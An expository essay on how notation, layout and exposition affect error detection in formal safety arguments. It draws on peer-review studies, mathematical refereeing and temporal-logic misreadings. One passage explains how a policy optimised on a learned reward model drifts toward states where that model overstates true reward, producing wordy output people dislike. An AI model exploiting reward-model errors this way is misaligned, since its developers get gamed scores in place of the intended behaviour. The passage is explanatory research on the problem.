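# How notation and exposition affect error detection in formal safety arguments

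## What reviewers look for and how presentation hides it

A formal safety argument uses a proof, or explicit claims linked to reasons and evidence, to argue that a system will not cause some harm. Regulators already demand very strict safety certification for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI also needs something stricter than testing, and that above some level of risk a developer should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a proof. A formal alignment proposal is closely related. It proposes a way to make an AI system act as intended, and it states and argues for its central claim mathematically.

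The reviewer of a formal safety argument may be a journal referee, a regulator, a rival research group or, increasingly, a language model, and all of them rely mostly on the text. An author decides which symbols to label, which steps to put on their own line and which conditions to leave unstated. These choices can change the odds that a reviewer finds a mistake, even when the mathematics stays the same.

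### The parts of a safety argument

Different parts of a formal safety argument can fail in different ways. The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues has a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable), and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the proof is about the model, checking the proof can't show whether the model resembles the world. For finding errors, it works better to divide the argument slightly more finely, into definitions, assumptions, main claim, derivation, and the link from the mathematics to the real system.

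A definition can fail by giving a term the wrong meaning. Proving that an AI system never harms anyone requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to obtain. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a different problem, in which every step of an argument is fine but a term's meaning has changed slightly by the end, so a reviewer who checks the steps one at a time finds nothing to object to.

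A false assumption is easy to argue about once somebody has written it down. A hidden premise, an assumption that a step needs but the author never states, is worse. Saldivar and Slivinski give an example from number theory in which a proof opens with "let p be an odd prime" and soon applies a theorem about a second number, a. The theorem applies only if p does not divide a, but the author never mentions this.

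The main claim can be true and properly proved, yet not be the claim anybody needed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote together with machine-checked proofs. In one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, an encoding routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code still met every proof obligation, and the smallest version passed its test vectors. Only known-answer tests for the larger versions revealed the defect.

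Most people think of errors in a proof as errors in the derivation: a slip in arithmetic, a theorem applied where its conditions fail, a circular step, or a citation to a result that does not exist. Errors can also occur in the link between the proof and the real system, as the history of CompCert shows. CompCert is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed its known bugs and found none in the verified parts. The bugs were in the specification and in code that the proof did not cover, and most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. Once a machine has checked the derivation, the remaining errors are in the places where the mathematics connects to something outside it. Most safety arguments for AI have no such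 check, so their derivations may contain errors too.

### A proof with a hole in it

Suppose a developer cannot write down what people want from an AI system, so she trains a second model to predict it from human ratings. This second model is a reward model, and it is a standard ingredient of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Write R for the true reward, which nobody observes directly, and R̂ for the learned one. A policy is a rule for acting; to keep things simple, let a policy just choose which state of the world to end up in. The developer picks the policy that scores highest on R̂. An author might defend her choice with this claim:

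> If R̂ differs from R by at most ε on average, then the policy that maximizes R̂ loses at most 2ε of true reward compared with the best policy.

The proof takes three lines. Call the best policy p and the policy that maximizes the learned reward q, and write E for the average. The loss is

E[R(p)] − E[R(q)] = (E[R(p)] − E[R̂(p)]) + (E[R̂(p)] − E[R̂(q)]) + (E[R̂(q)] − E[R(q)])

The equation holds because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same two quantities. The first and third brackets each compare true and learned reward for one policy. By assumption these differ by at most ε, so each bracket is at most ε. The second bracket cannot be positive, because q has the highest learned reward. The loss is the sum of the three brackets, so it is at most 2ε.

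This is badly wrong. "On average" in the assumption means an average over the training distribution, the states for which the developer collected ratings. In the first and third brackets, E has to mean an average over the states that p or q chooses, and the assumption puts no useful limit on the error there.

A counterexample has 100 equally likely training states. In 99 of them, the true reward and the learned reward R̂ are both 0.9. In the last one, the learned reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The average error is 1/100, or 0.01, so according to the claim the loss is at most 0.02. But the policy that maximizes R̂ chooses the last state and gets a true reward of 0, while the best policy gets 0.9. The loss is therefore 0.9, which is 45 times the claimed maximum.

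With these numbers the first bracket is 0, the second is −0.1 and the third is 1. So the third bracket is the load-bearing step, the one whose failure brings down the conclusion, while the identical reasoning in the first bracket happens to do no harm. Better average accuracy doesn't help either. With 1,000 states and still only one bad one, the average error falls to 0.001, the promise tightens to 0.002, and the loss is 0.9 as before. (A limit on the error in every state, in place of the average, would rescue the proof.)

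The same gap appears when people train language models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that predicts well on its training distribution is not guaranteed to predict well on the distribution that the optimized policy produces. The policy may drift towards answers that were rare or absent in the original data, and can produce repetitive or wordy text that scores well but that people dislike. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this happens because developers fit the reward model to the outputs of one policy and then use it to score another, which moves further from the first as training continues.

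### Two ways to miss an error

Suppose a reviewer has read the three-line proof and approved it. Was the reviewer careless, or was there nothing to see? Saldivar and Slivinski separate these two possibilities. In an exposure failure, the written form does not show the error as anything that even a perfect checker of the text would reject. In a judge failure, the error is there to be seen and the reviewer overlooks it. The chance of a miss is then

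P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses | exposed)

In words, the chance that an error gets through is the chance that it never shows on the page, plus the chance that it does show and the reviewer fails to notice it. With invented numbers, if 30% of errors are unexposed and the reviewer misses 20% of the rest, the total miss rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. Halving the reviewer's own miss rate lowers the total to 37%, and even a flawless reviewer would miss 30%. Halving the share of unexposed errors, with the reviewer's miss rate still at 20%, lowers the total to 32%.

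The bare E in the reward proof looks like an exposure failure. Each line is true under some reading of E, but no single reading makes every line true. If each E had its distribution written as a subscript, the assumption and the third bracket would have different subscripts, and a reviewer who let that mismatch pass would have committed a judge failure.

The formula counts every unexposed error as missed, but a good human reviewer can sometimes work out what the author left out. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians to judge six short proofs. The mathematicians split six to six on a proof that relied on unspecified "properties of e". One thought the argument was probably valid but worried about "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood", and so was looking for premises that the text did not contain. A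 reviewer's skill therefore mainly affects the second term of the formula, but it also affects the first to some extent.

Presentation affects both terms. Saldivar and Slivinski claim an effect only on the first for their method, which rewrites a proof as a chain of explicit changes. In their experiment, the method did help AI judges find hidden premises. They treat the second term as a matter of the judge's ability, but many psychology experiments suggest that presentation affects it too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. The error is visible and readers know enough to reject it, so the failure is almost entirely the judge's.

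Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review the earlier work and add four experiments of their own. In the original study, by Erickson and Mattson, people missed the wrong name in about 52% of questions that contained one, despite knowing the relevant fact. When the experimenters moved the wrong name to the front of the sentence and asked for a verdict of true or false, the figure dropped to 26.5%. Because the word order and the task changed together, the drop can't be credited to word order alone, but both are changes in presentation rather than in the reader's ability. Speckmann and Unkelbach found that paying people for correct answers reduced the error only slightly, so telling reviewers to try harder may not help much either.

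Readers are also more likely to miss a wrong word when it closely resembles the right one. The Moses illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead of Noah. Trivia questions are very different from proofs, but reviewers may similarly miss the difference between two averages over different distributions when both are written E, because the symbols look identical.

The survey on human feedback contains a small judge failure of its own, a sign error in the passage on this gap. The survey defines the true utility as the learned reward plus an error term, then warns of regions where that error is "systematically large and positive". Under that definition, the dangerous regions are those where the error is large and negative, because there the learned reward overstates the utility. The slip is only a sentence or two from the definition, but the point is so easy to follow that a reader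 will tend to supply the intended sign.

### Counting what reviewers find

To test whether a way of writing helps reviewers find errors, an experimenter needs to know how many errors a paper contains. Nobody knows this for ordinary papers, so experimenters usually plant flaws, called seeded errors, and count how many reviewers notice each one.

The count gives recall, the share of the real errors that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are real errors; the rest are false alarms. A reviewer who raises 15 objections and finds 6 of 10 errors has a recall of 60% and a precision of 40%. Either number alone is easy to inflate, since a reviewer can get perfect recall by objecting to every line, or perfect precision by raising only the one objection they are sure of.

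Recall and precision also need different experiments. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, measured recall by planting 90 errors in 15 papers. To measure precision, the researchers judged by hand whether each of 316 objections the tool had raised against 60 published papers was right. Judging objections by hand is much more laborious than planting errors, and many experimenters skip it.

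In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors and made 512 comments. The runner-up, the same model with less reasoning, found 66 but made 704 comments. Litvak acknowledges that he did not check how many of the comments were sound. The models date from spring 2026, so the scores are already old.

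The pattern of misses is likely to last longer. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, the same kind of error as a missing subscript, where Litvak had deleted something rather than altered it. From one paper, he had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both how well AI reviewers detect errors and how often they raise false alarms. They planted 357 errors of three grades of severity in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. In mathematics, the grades ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term, through a swapped operator, to an equation whose units make no sense. They also gave every reviewer an unaltered copy of each paper. Real papers have errors of their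 own, so each objection to an unaltered copy has to be checked before it is counted as a false alarm. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

Some of their planted errors misreported what a cited paper had found. On the astrophysics papers, the one system that always fetched and read the cited papers caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. The text alone often gives no sign of such an error, so catching it depends on whether the reviewer has the cited paper as well as on what the author wrote.

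Human reviewers set a low baseline for error detection. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, using medical papers rather than proofs. Each of three papers contained nine major planted errors, and the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of them on average, or about 30%, according to the summary in *Keep calm and carry on*.

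However carefully errors are seeded, a reviewer who finds them may still do badly on real ones, because, as Litvak points out, nobody knows how errors are distributed in real papers. His first batch was so obvious that the models found nearly everything, and he had to start deleting text to make the test harder. Proofs present a second difficulty. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes but disagreed widely about the other three, partly over how much an author may leave unsaid. They declined to score anybody's answers as correct. If experts can't agree whether an unstated assumption is an error, then recall and precision have no firm meaning for hidden premises. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting premises that are false, as in the reward example, where a hundred states and some arithmetic are enough to show that the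 premise is false.

### Comprehension and detection

Much of the research on how to write mathematics measures whether readers understand it rather than whether they find its errors. Inglis and Alcock distinguish these two kinds of reading by the reader's goal. Someone reading to comprehend a proof assumes it is valid, at least at first, because of who wrote it or where it appeared, and tries to see how it works. A reader who is validating the proof tries to determine whether it is valid.

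A student could explain where the three brackets in the reward proof come from, why the middle one cannot be positive and why the answer has a 2 in it. She would pass any reasonable comprehension test and still believe a false theorem. Her skill at understanding might even make the error harder for her to spot, because understanding a terse proof means filling in whatever reading makes the next line true, and a bare E always has such a reading.

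Some evidence conflicts with this, though. Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, tested 153 undergraduate mathematics students on all three activities and compared five statistical models of the skills behind them. The best-fitting model had one skill for constructing proofs and another for both comprehending and validating them. Students who are good at comprehending proofs also tend to be good at validating them.

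That finding is about differences between people, so it doesn't show that a change in layout which helps a given reader understand a proof will also help her find its flaw. An experiment that reports only comprehension scores can't show whether layout affects error detection. To test that, the experimenter has to plant errors and count how many readers find.

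## How referees check mathematical proofs

Mathematicians already have a system for finding errors in formal arguments. Before a journal publishes a proof, an editor sends it to another mathematician, the referee. Researchers have studied this system mostly by asking people about it rather than by planting errors in proofs. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and collected 100 full referee reports, 120 shorter opinions and 50 emails. The editors came mainly from high-ranking journals, where refereeing is probably most careful.

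Leading journals judge a result's importance before anybody checks whether it is correct. Greiffenhagen describes this practice in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), which draws on the same interviews. The editor asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion", and the mathematician reads the introduction and skims the rest. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. Another asks the expert to assume that all the proofs are correct and clearly written. The proof is checked only if the opinion is favorable, and somebody else, often a more junior mathematician, does the checking. Editors at some journals estimate that a paper that reaches this stage has an 80–90% chance of acceptance.

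Usually only one referee checks a proof. Editors told Greiffenhagen that a second report would duplicate too much effort, so they ask for one only at top journals, for especially noteworthy results, or when a paper draws on several subfields. His interviewees spend eight to ten hours on an average paper and sometimes 50 or more, compared with two to six hours in studies of other disciplines.

### Where referees look

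Few referees read a proof line by line. Greiffenhagen summarizes three smaller studies. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors, and only half expected a referee to check every detail. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically compared a paper's results with what they already knew and checked in detail only what looked surprising or suspicious. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found no common practice, with some checking everything and others trusting certain authors.

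His own interviewees describe much the same habits. A referee looks for the main structure of the argument, skips the steps she could do herself, and spends her time on the ones she does not know how to do. One mathematician opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because he has thought about the problem before and knows the difficulty has to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believed the second part because it was plausible.

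Referees slow down when a theorem looks too strong for the method behind it, or when a small lemma does not fit with what they know of the area. The writing can also point to a problem, when the level of detail suddenly drops and the text becomes a little careless. Referees also read more closely when an author is unknown, or is established but working outside their usual field.

A referee with these habits could easily pass the reward proof. Its first and third brackets look like routine uses of the assumption, and a reader who finds the first plausible has no obvious reason to question the third. Someone who has trained reward models would know to check it. Mathematics editors try to find referees with this kind of experience, and in some specialties there may be only five such people in the world. Formal alignment proposals are newer, and fewer people have seen enough of them fail to know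 which steps to check, so reviewers probably depend more on the author to point out the difficult one.

Interviews can't show how many errors this kind of reading misses, and mathematics differs too much from medicine to borrow the 30% detection rate from the *BMJ* trial. A medical reviewer has to take the data on trust, whereas a mathematical referee can redo most of the argument from the paper itself, although it does lean on other papers. She also spends longer on it, so she might find more errors. But she usually has no colleague to catch what she misses. Two reviewers who each independently found 30% of the errors would find 51% between them, and three would find 66%.

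The larger obstacle is that a planted error is plainly an error, while most of what mathematical referees report is less clear-cut.

### Gaps

According to Greiffenhagen's editors, referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. Much more often, they find what mathematicians call a gap, a place where they can't see how the author got from one line to the next.

Gaps are a normal part of mathematical writing. If an author wrote out every step, the proof would be too long for anyone to take in, so she writes "it follows that" or "it is easy to see that" and relies on the reader to supply the rest. In one report in the collection, the referee complained that lengthy passages made the paper hard to read and asked the authors to shorten it. In other reports, referees complained that authors left too much to the reader, "making it difficult to verify" the proof.

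Real errors tend to be in the steps that authors skip. None of the interviewees thought that authors leave these gaps to deceive referees. An author skips a step because it looks obvious to her, but if it is wrong, writing it down might have shown her the problem. The word "clearly" is therefore evidence that the author believes the step, but only weak evidence that the step holds.

A referee often can't tell what kind of gap she has found. The gap may be easy to fill, the step may be false, or she may not know something that every specialist knows. One referee wrote that a proof had a gap and that he didn't know how serious it was. Another looked again at a revised paper and could no longer see why he had objected. The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, had earlier listened to Wiles lecture on the same material without noticing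 anything wrong. While refereeing, Katz emailed Wiles frequent questions, which Wiles answered easily until one turned out to concern a fundamental flaw. Wiles later repaired the proof.

Occasionally nobody can determine whether a proof is correct. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks checking a paper that neither believed, but they couldn't find a mistake. Another editor asked several experts for a quick opinion on a paper and got no replies. Someone eventually told him at a party that the specialists doubted the result but hadn't found the error yet.

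A formal argument is harder to attack when its author leaves out steps. A referee can refute a false statement with a counterexample, but if a step is missing, she can only say that she remains unconvinced. The author can go on believing the proof, and neither is being unreasonable. A journal can end the stalemate by declining the paper after a few failed revisions, but a regulator deciding whether an AI system may run needs a rule about who has to fill the gap.

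### Do experts agree?

The 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study agreed about short proofs with clear mistakes but disagreed about the others. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 resulting solutions. At least two referees judged each solution, without knowing which system had produced it.

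The referees chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Some of them asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers replied that a solution with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was so confident a competent mathematician could fix the problem that she wouldn't need to see the correction. This test is a useful way to decide whether a gap is harmless, because it doesn't require referees to agree on how much an author may leave unsaid in general.

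The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. In their summaries, they recorded few serious disagreements between referees. Inglis and Alcock found much less agreement, but these referees had advantages. In their comments, they compared the AI solutions with the problem author's own proof, which an ordinary referee does not have. They also met in person and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points.

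Even so, the referees argued over a solution to a problem about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of linear independence. The solution relied on a fact for which it cited two works, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true. They spent a lot of time on it, came up with some ideas for a proof, and agreed that completing one would take substantial work. They then debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected it, although nobody had shown that the disputed step was false.

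By contrast, a solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation identified a certain property as the key point and cited a theorem to establish it. The argument needed the property to hold everywhere, but the theorem guarantees it only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Once an expert had named the hypothesis that the solution violated, little was left to dispute. The reward proof stretches its assumption in a similar way.

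### Correct proofs that are hard to check

The First Proof referees also commented on the writing, and some of their complaints were about checking. One solution computed homology, which is roughly an algebraic record of the holes in a shape. Mathematicians have several frameworks for this, and the solution indicated which one it used only by a single "cellular" near the end. Abouzaid and colleagues report that this made the solution difficult to verify. Yet one referee ranked it among the two best written on that problem, so evidently a proof can read well and still be awkward to check.

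Another solution to the same problem used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement and found the proof correct on that reading. They were probably right, but a reviewer who supplies a missing definition is partly repairing the argument she is supposed to test. If the guess were less charitable or the author less competent, the same habit could hide an error.

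A solution to a combinatorics problem was harder to check because the text never cited the papers in its bibliography, though they were the right ones, and because it called some recent results "standard". One solution used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect, but the editors' summary doesn't mention any difficulty in verifying the argument, perhaps because experts could see what the symbols were meant to be.

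Referees didn't always agree on which texts were hard to check. Two referees accepted the mathematics in a solution to a problem about lattices, but one wrote that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The other described the same text as "pretty routine to check", though poor at explaining its ideas.

More detail did not always help referees, who found one solution so pedantic that they had trouble following its reasoning. Across the whole set, the AI systems tended to write out routine steps meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This doesn't help a referee who skips the routine parts anyway, and it may make a proof look more thorough than it is.

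All the solutions that drew these complaints about checking turned out to be correct, so the comments show that poor exposition made the referees work harder, but not that it made anyone miss an error. The grades can't show this either, because the organizers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition.

A second record from 2026 has a similar limitation. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by an internal model, with formal versions of the principal results in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result. They had contributed to the assessments,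 so they are not independent judges of them.

Chapter 8 proves a sharp inequality from Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex bodies. One of its two reviewers recommended minor revision. The other recommended major revision because several passages of analysis were too compressed to check independently, including the treatment of some limits and the hypotheses behind the positivity arguments. Neither reviewer found an error.

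Lean has checked the formal version of the theorem, so the reviewers disagree mainly about the text. A formal proof doesn't guarantee that every sentence of the version written for people is correct, and the stricter reviewer was judging that version. The case illustrates that a correct theorem can get quite different verdicts depending on how much each reader is willing to fill in, but two reviewers are too few to show how often compressed writing has this effect.

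Sienicki and Sienicki sort what a reviewer has established into four outcomes. The scheme is useful because an ordinary verdict such as "major revision" can mean any of them.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mathematical error | The reviewer establishes a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample. | A First Proof solution rested on a lemma to which the referees found an explicit counterexample. |
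| Unresolved proof gap | The author has not justified a necessary step well enough for others to verify it. | The matroid solution relied on a fact that is not in the literature. |
| Expository omission | A reader can recover the missing derivation without changing the claim. | Chapter 10 of the OpenAI results calls an optimization "direct" without showing the steps. |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer has not checked deeply enough to judge the step either way. | Chapter 8, where some analysis was too compressed to check. |

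If a reviewer of the reward proof asks which states the bare E averages over and the author has no answer, the proof has an unresolved gap. The gap becomes a confirmed error when the reviewer produces the example with a hundred states. If she had read only the first bracket and assumed that the third was similar, her honest report would be "verification incomplete", even if she felt satisfied with the proof.

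Compressed writing makes it hard to tell a gap in a proof from incomplete verification by the reviewer. If she can't follow a passage, she doesn't know whether the author left something out or she needs another week to check it. Sienicki and Sienicki leave both possibilities open for Chapter 8, which they classify as "verification incomplete" while adding that its presentation may contain unresolved gaps.

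### Errors that surface later

Nobody knows how many published proofs are wrong. Greiffenhagen quotes a former editor who said, partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers have flaws. He also mentions a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. His interviewees believe that serious mistakes are rare and that other mathematicians eventually find the ones that matter, usually while trying to use a result in their own work. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. Several interviewees had seen authors discover errors in their own papers after acceptance.

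OpenAI's larger release put unusual pressure on this process on 6 October 2026, when the company posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that the company published an explanation of the flaw with each withdrawn paper. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements, and others clarified assumptions and dependencies.

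The episode shows how far a small slip can spread when manuscripts depend on one another. 金融界 doesn't say who noticed the sign error or how, so we can't tell whether the notation helped, or whether the finder was reading closely, trying to use the result or running software.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other 705, because the first few days could only turn up errors that somebody happened to find quickly. Refereeing all 722 at eight hours each would take one person about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

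Software can process that many manuscripts much faster, and people have begun using AI to look for errors in preprints on a large scale. Such a search produces a list of flags. As with a referee's objection, someone has to go back to the manuscript and establish that the statement is false or the inference invalid before counting a flag as an error. In their audit of the ten earlier results, Sienicki and Sienicki had to withdraw a mathematically plausible objection to Chapter 6 because software had dropped an overbar when it extracted the formula from the PDF.

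## How readers misunderstand formal statements

The overbar missing from Chapter 6 was a short stroke above one letter. The chapter is about playing many copies of a game at once, and the condition in the manuscript is

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ_{i ∉ D} P(W̄_i | W_D) > δ

Roughly, W_i is the event of winning copy i, W_D is the event of winning every copy in the set D, and the overbar means "not". The condition is that, given wins in D, the average probability of losing one of the other copies is above δ. Without the overbar, this becomes the average probability of winning one. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the objection could even support a counterexample to the altered formula. They recommend checking the typeset source whenever an objection depends on a sign, complement, index or hypothesis.

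The altered formula didn't look damaged, because a formula that loses a mark is often still well-formed. If the manuscript had used a separate letter for losing, say L_i, the extraction would probably have kept it.

In this case, software changed the formula before the reviewer saw it, but people also misread formulas that reach them unchanged. A formal statement is a claim or requirement written in a logical language whose rules determine exactly what the statement means. Readers have to know and apply those rules, but they often interpret the statement as they would ordinary language.

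### A small formula and its misreadings

Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL) to write requirements for robots, hardware and other systems that run over time. LTL adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written ⇒).

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds now and at every later step |
| F(x) | x holds now or at some later step |
| X(x) | x holds at the next step |
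| x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds at every step before that |

The formula G(alarm ⇒ X(off)) means that whenever the alarm sounds, the machine is off one step later. Without the G, the formula applies only to an alarm at the first step. A machine whose alarm is silent at that step satisfies the shorter formula, even if it keeps running through every later alarm. If an engineer proves that her machine satisfies the shorter formula, a reviewer who reads an "always" into it will believe that the alarm stops the machine. Checking the proof won't correct him, because the proof has no mistake in it.

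People do misread LTL formulas with no G in front as rules that always apply. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied students at one American university over two years, as well as 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before. The project began after two members of the team attended a robot planning talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in his introduction to LTL. One question in the study asked for the meaning of R ⇒ X(X(X(R))). Each researcher received a random selection of questions, so only about 17 would have seen this one. Four of them misread it as a rule that always applies, as did four of the 11 students in the last round.

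Readers also often misread U. The formula "braking U stopped" guarantees that the vehicle stops, but many readers think that braking forever without stopping would satisfy it too. About half of the 57 students in the second round made this mistake, and so did nine of the 11 in the last. Other readers thought that in "x U y", x has to end when y begins, or attached the right condition to the wrong step.

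The harm done by misreading a formula depends on whether the formula is a guarantee or an assumption. A reader who thinks a guarantee is stronger than it is gets false assurance, while one who thinks it is weaker will at worst raise a needless objection. With an assumption, the more harmful mistake is to think it is weaker than it is, because the reader will then believe that the theorem covers cases it doesn't.

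Readers also tend to picture the case the author had in mind. The formula G(Red ⇒ (X(not Red) and X(X(Red)))) means that whenever the red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes on again at the one after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, although a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula.

Reading formulas was easier than writing them. The students got 23–24% wrong when translating formulas into English and 47% wrong when translating English into formulas. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. Even leading specialists make these mistakes. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested 24 people at or connected with a 2023 research symposium on temporal logic in AI. The participants got about 20% of the descriptions and 34% of the formulas wrong, though many of the questions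 were about a less familiar variant of the logic, used for runs that end. The study also found a misreading that its designers hadn't expected, in which people take X(X(x)) to require x at the next step as well as the one after.

### A readable word that misled its readers

One of the errors in the 2022 study led to a change in a programming tool. The second-round students used Electrum, which adds LTL to Alloy, a language for modeling software designs. Electrum replaces the single letters with English words, so G becomes "always" and X becomes "after". One question asked students to write the red-light rule described above, under which a light that is on must be off one step later and back on two steps later. One answer was

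`always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)`

As English, this is understandable. The student used "after" to connect two events, the way people normally do. But Electrum's "after" applies only to what follows it, and Electrum also inserted an "and" wherever two terms had only a space between them. It therefore interpreted the answer as

`always (Red and after (not Red) and (not Red) and after Red)`

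This formula requires the light to be both on and off at every step, which is impossible, but Electrum accepted it as well formed.

In response, Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" in later teaching, and their data suggest that this helped. They also took the problem to the board that maintains Alloy, which agreed that the language should insert an "and" only at line breaks. The student's formula is now a syntax error, so reviewers don't have to find the mistake themselves.

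English words are easier to read than single letters, but here the familiar word caused the error because it already had a meaning. Formal alignment proposals use many such words, including "safe", "aligned" and "harm". They give each word one exact meaning, but readers already know several others.

### Drawing the wrong conclusion

A reviewer who understands every symbol still has to work out what follows from the statement. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested this in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, using Z, a notation for specifying software. All 120 participants knew some Z and were trained in logic. In the experiment on "if … then" rules, 40 people saw a rule and a fact, both written in Z, and chose a conclusion from a list that included "nothing".

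| The rule is "if p then q", and the fact is | Correct conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | 98% |
| not q | not p | 83% |
| q | nothing follows | 85% |
| not p | nothing follows | 73% |

In one task about a nuclear reactor, the status report is not "Ok" if the coolant temperature exceeds the maximum. A reader who sees that the status is not "Ok" can't conclude that the coolant is too hot, because the status may have changed for some other reason. On some tasks, up to 45% of participants drew this kind of invalid conclusion.

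Half of the participants saw rules about realistic systems, and half saw the same logic applied to shapes and colors. The realistic group did better, with 90% correct against 79%. But the abstract group did better on many tasks in the other three experiments, so Vinter and colleagues warn against concluding that authors should use meaningful names. Meaningful names let readers use what they know about the subject, which helps only when that knowledge agrees with the logic.

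Their evidence on the direction of a rule is more useful to an author. From the results they built a statistical model that predicts how likely a given reader is to draw a given inference correctly. They applied it to the specification of a guided missile, which contains the rule

current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss

The report is "Hit", and the reader has to conclude that the missile is at its target. This means reasoning backwards, from "not q" to "not p". The model predicts that an expert fails 4.4% of the time. Since the report can only be "Hit" or "Miss", the author could instead write

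report = Hit ⇒ current = target

The two rules are logically equivalent, but the reader can now reason forwards. The expert's predicted failure rate falls to 0.5%, and by the same formula a novice's falls from about 21% to 2.9%.

These are predictions, and nobody in the study read both versions of the missile rule. The model also explains only 18% of the variation in the answers. Still, almost everyone reasoned correctly in the forward direction, so an author who knows which conclusion the argument needs can reasonably write the rule so that readers reach it by reasoning forward. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) describes the whole series of studies, which tested whether people make the same errors in Z that psychologists had found in ordinary language, and found that they mostly do.

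### Approving a bad specification

The Z tasks needed only one inference each. Reviewers of a safety specification have a harder task, because they must decide whether it rules out every bad outcome. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits to LTL. For instance, G_[0,30](distance > 1) means that the distance stays above 1 from time 0 to time 30.

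Most participants were volunteers from the general public. The researchers also wrote to formal methods groups, and 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods. Everyone received an introduction to the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases, each with a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a losing plan.

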